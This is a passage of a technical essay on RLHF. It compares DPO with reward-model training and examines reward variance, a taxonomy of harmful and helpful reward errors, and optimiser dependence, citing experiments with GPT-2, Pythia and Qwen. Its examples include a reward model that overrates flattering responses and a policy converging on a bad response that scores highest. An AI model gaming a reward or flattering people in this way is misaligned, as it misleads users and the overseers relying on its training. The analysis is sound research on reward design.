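If the reward model and the policy are the same size, the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too weak. A reward model only has to score complete responses, but a policy generates one token at a time, and each choice has to depend on the value of the unfinished response it would produce. In the tilted policy, that value is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions. Even a simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy, because the right next token depends on everything the reference policy might generate afterwards.

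DPO has to learn this complicated target from the preference data, which can take more comparisons than learning a reward model. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features, which makes the reward easier to learn. DPO's target for the first token also includes the value of the possible second tokens, which can depend on all d features. With n comparisons, the squared error is about k·log(d)/n for the reward model and d/n for DPO. If d is 1,000 and k is 10, the reward model needs roughly a fourteenth as much data as DPO to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

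That advantage requires an estimator that searches over sets of features, which is slow when d is large. A faster estimator has a guarantee of √(k·log(d)/n), which in this example is smaller than d/n only below about 14,500 comparisons. The proof that DPO can't do better than d/n applies only when n is at least roughly d², or a million comparisons. These ranges don't overlap, so the theory doesn't prove that the faster estimator has an advantage at any sample size.

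The experiments testing these predictions used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with a public harmlessness model as the true reward. The weak policy had the first half of its layers frozen, and the weak reward model had only its last block and output layer trained. RLHF beat online DPO when the policy was weak and the reward was exact. Online DPO won when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer.

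These results match the theory, but the RLHF runs used a regression loss instead of PPO. Online DPO also learned from exact preference probabilities computed with the true reward, so better information partly explains why it beat RLHF with a weak reward model.

Shi and colleagues also cite the 2023 film-review experiment, in which DPO beat PPO, as an example of a weak reward model. A weak reward model can't fully explain that result, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that learned from the true reward. The later programming experiments, in which PPO with rewards from test cases beat DPO, fit the theory better.

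### Reward variance and the speed of training

Even if the network can represent the best policy, training may take a very long time to reach it. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these logits. Following the exact gradient of the average reward changes the logit of response y at the rate

π(y) · [r(y) − r̄],

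where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. If all the responses that the policy is likely to give have nearly the same reward, every logit changes slowly.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this with the reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times as long, other things being equal. The result applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

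High accuracy doesn't prevent slow training, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. The paper proves that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate model scores one good response far above the rest. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the rewards.

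The essay example shows that the better reward model can depend on the optimiser. The noncommittal, useful and flattering responses have gold rewards of 0, 1 and −1. The original reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so it overrates flattery. A second reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and −0.01, which is the correct order. The table shows the average gold reward after best-of-4 and after one unit of gradient training without a KL penalty. The starting policy averages 0.20.

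| Reward model | Best-of-4 | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order, small differences | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Overrates flattery | 0.18 | 0.25 |

With unlimited training, the accurate model would produce a policy that is always useful, and the other model would produce one that always flatters. The accurate model therefore has no model error, and its loss of 0.80 after gradient training is all optimiser error. The other model has a model error of 2.00, but its optimiser error is −1.25, so its total loss is only 0.75.

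Multiplying the accurate model's rewards by 100 would solve the problem in this example, where the gradient is exact. Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of responses, and larger rewards amplify the noise as well as the signal. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the pattern of the paper's results.

The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. A larger reward model supplied the true reward. The researchers trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards while keeping their order. The table shows three of the five trained proxies, the sixth proxy and the true reward, with their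 scores on a common scale.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct order, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

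The proxy with the correct order but small differences in reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained proxies did better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from trained proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

Across the six proxies, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Six proxies is a very small sample, and the correlation for accuracy is negative largely because the set deliberately included a perfectly accurate but slow proxy.

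Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that singles out one excellent response gives high variance if the policy often produces that response and almost none if it rarely does. When the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

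### Harmless, helpful and harmful errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same update rule to classify reward errors by their effect on training. An error in a response's score is usually harmless if the score is still below the policy's average, because training won't make that response more common. The exception is an error that gives the best response too low a score.

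Errors on very improbable responses are also harmless for a while, because each response's effect on training is proportional to its probability. But this guarantee weakens quickly. In their simplest setting, each extra unit of training time lowers the probability below which errors are safe by a factor of about 22,000. If a nonsense response with a one-in-a-billion probability had the highest score, it would determine the exact optimum, so the reward model could have a huge model error that a short training run never encounters.

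An error can even help if it gives a low score to a mediocre response. Suppose a policy gives an excellent response 1% of the time, a passable one 93% and a poor one 6%, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is 0.69. Under the true reward, the passable response's logit initially rises about 30 times as fast as the excellent one's because the policy gives the passable response much more often, so the probability of the excellent response falls by about 8% per unit of time. If the reward model wrongly scores the passable response at −1, that probability initially rises by about 4% per unit of time instead.

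The initial reward variance is 0.18 under the true reward and 0.04 under the altered one, which would wrongly suggest that training is faster under the true reward. But under the true reward, the variance collapses later, when the policy gives the passable response almost every time and has little left to learn from. Shang and colleagues prove that this stall can last arbitrarily long as the excellent response's initial probability p approaches zero. The time needed to get close to the best true reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) under the true reward and at most as fast as 1/p under the altered one. With the rewards in this example, the proof requires p to be below about one in a million. In their simulations with exact gradients, the stall also lengthened as p fell.

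The best-known harmful error gives a bad response the highest score, so training converges on it. The same analysis identifies a less obvious error, in which a common but poor response gets a middling score. The policy can then stall at that response even though the best response still scores highest. This error doesn't change the exact optimum, so it causes optimiser error but no model error.

The classification also depends on how the network generalises. If the network represents the excellent and passable responses as similar, making the passable one more likely also makes the excellent one more likely. Giving the passable response a low score could then stop the policy from reaching the excellent one. If training pushes the two in opposite directions, the stall gets worse.

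Developers could use the classification to improve accuracy tests. Shang and colleagues propose ignoring a ranking mistake when every worse response in the comparison scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. This adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Weighting the comparisons by how likely the policy was to write the responses didn't consistently improve the predictions.

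The researchers also tested whether to reward partly correct responses. They gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model prompts with two constraints each, such as starting the response with a verb, and counted a response as correct only if it met both. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. Both rewards are highest for a fully correct response, so neither has any model error if the network can learn both constraints. But when one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both.

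When the two constraints were about equally easy, the all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards both tended to work. In some other cases, only partial credit succeeded. A policy that almost never gives a fully correct response gets almost no signal from an all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and switching later did better.

### Which results carry over to another optimiser

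Changing the reward model while keeping the optimiser fixed doesn't isolate the model error, because the new reward also changes how far the optimiser gets. In the partial-credit experiment, both rewards have the same optimum, yet the whole difference in results would be attributed to model error. The regret ratios that Wen and colleagues measured with PPO have this problem, and so does the difference between robot policies trained on Robometer and on the true drawer opening. Both results are valid for the optimisers used, but the same rewards could rank differently under another optimiser, as in the essay example.

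For any fixed combination of reward model, policy class and training run, the brackets add up exactly to the total loss, because each is the difference between the true values of two specific policies. The representation error and the model error don't depend on the optimiser, provided that the proxy is fixed in advance. A loss measured after training also includes the optimiser's contribution, which depends on both the reward and the algorithm. A developer therefore can't measure PPO's optimiser error on one reward model and subtract it from the results on another.

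Finley and Joachims faced a similar problem with energy models trained using an approximate solver, and they tested every combination of training and prediction solver. A comparable test here would train policies on several reward models with several optimisers. If one reward model does worse with every optimiser, its ranking is more likely to be at fault. If it does well with best-of-n but badly with PPO, the developer should check its reward variance and look for common, mediocre responses before concluding that it ranks responses badly.
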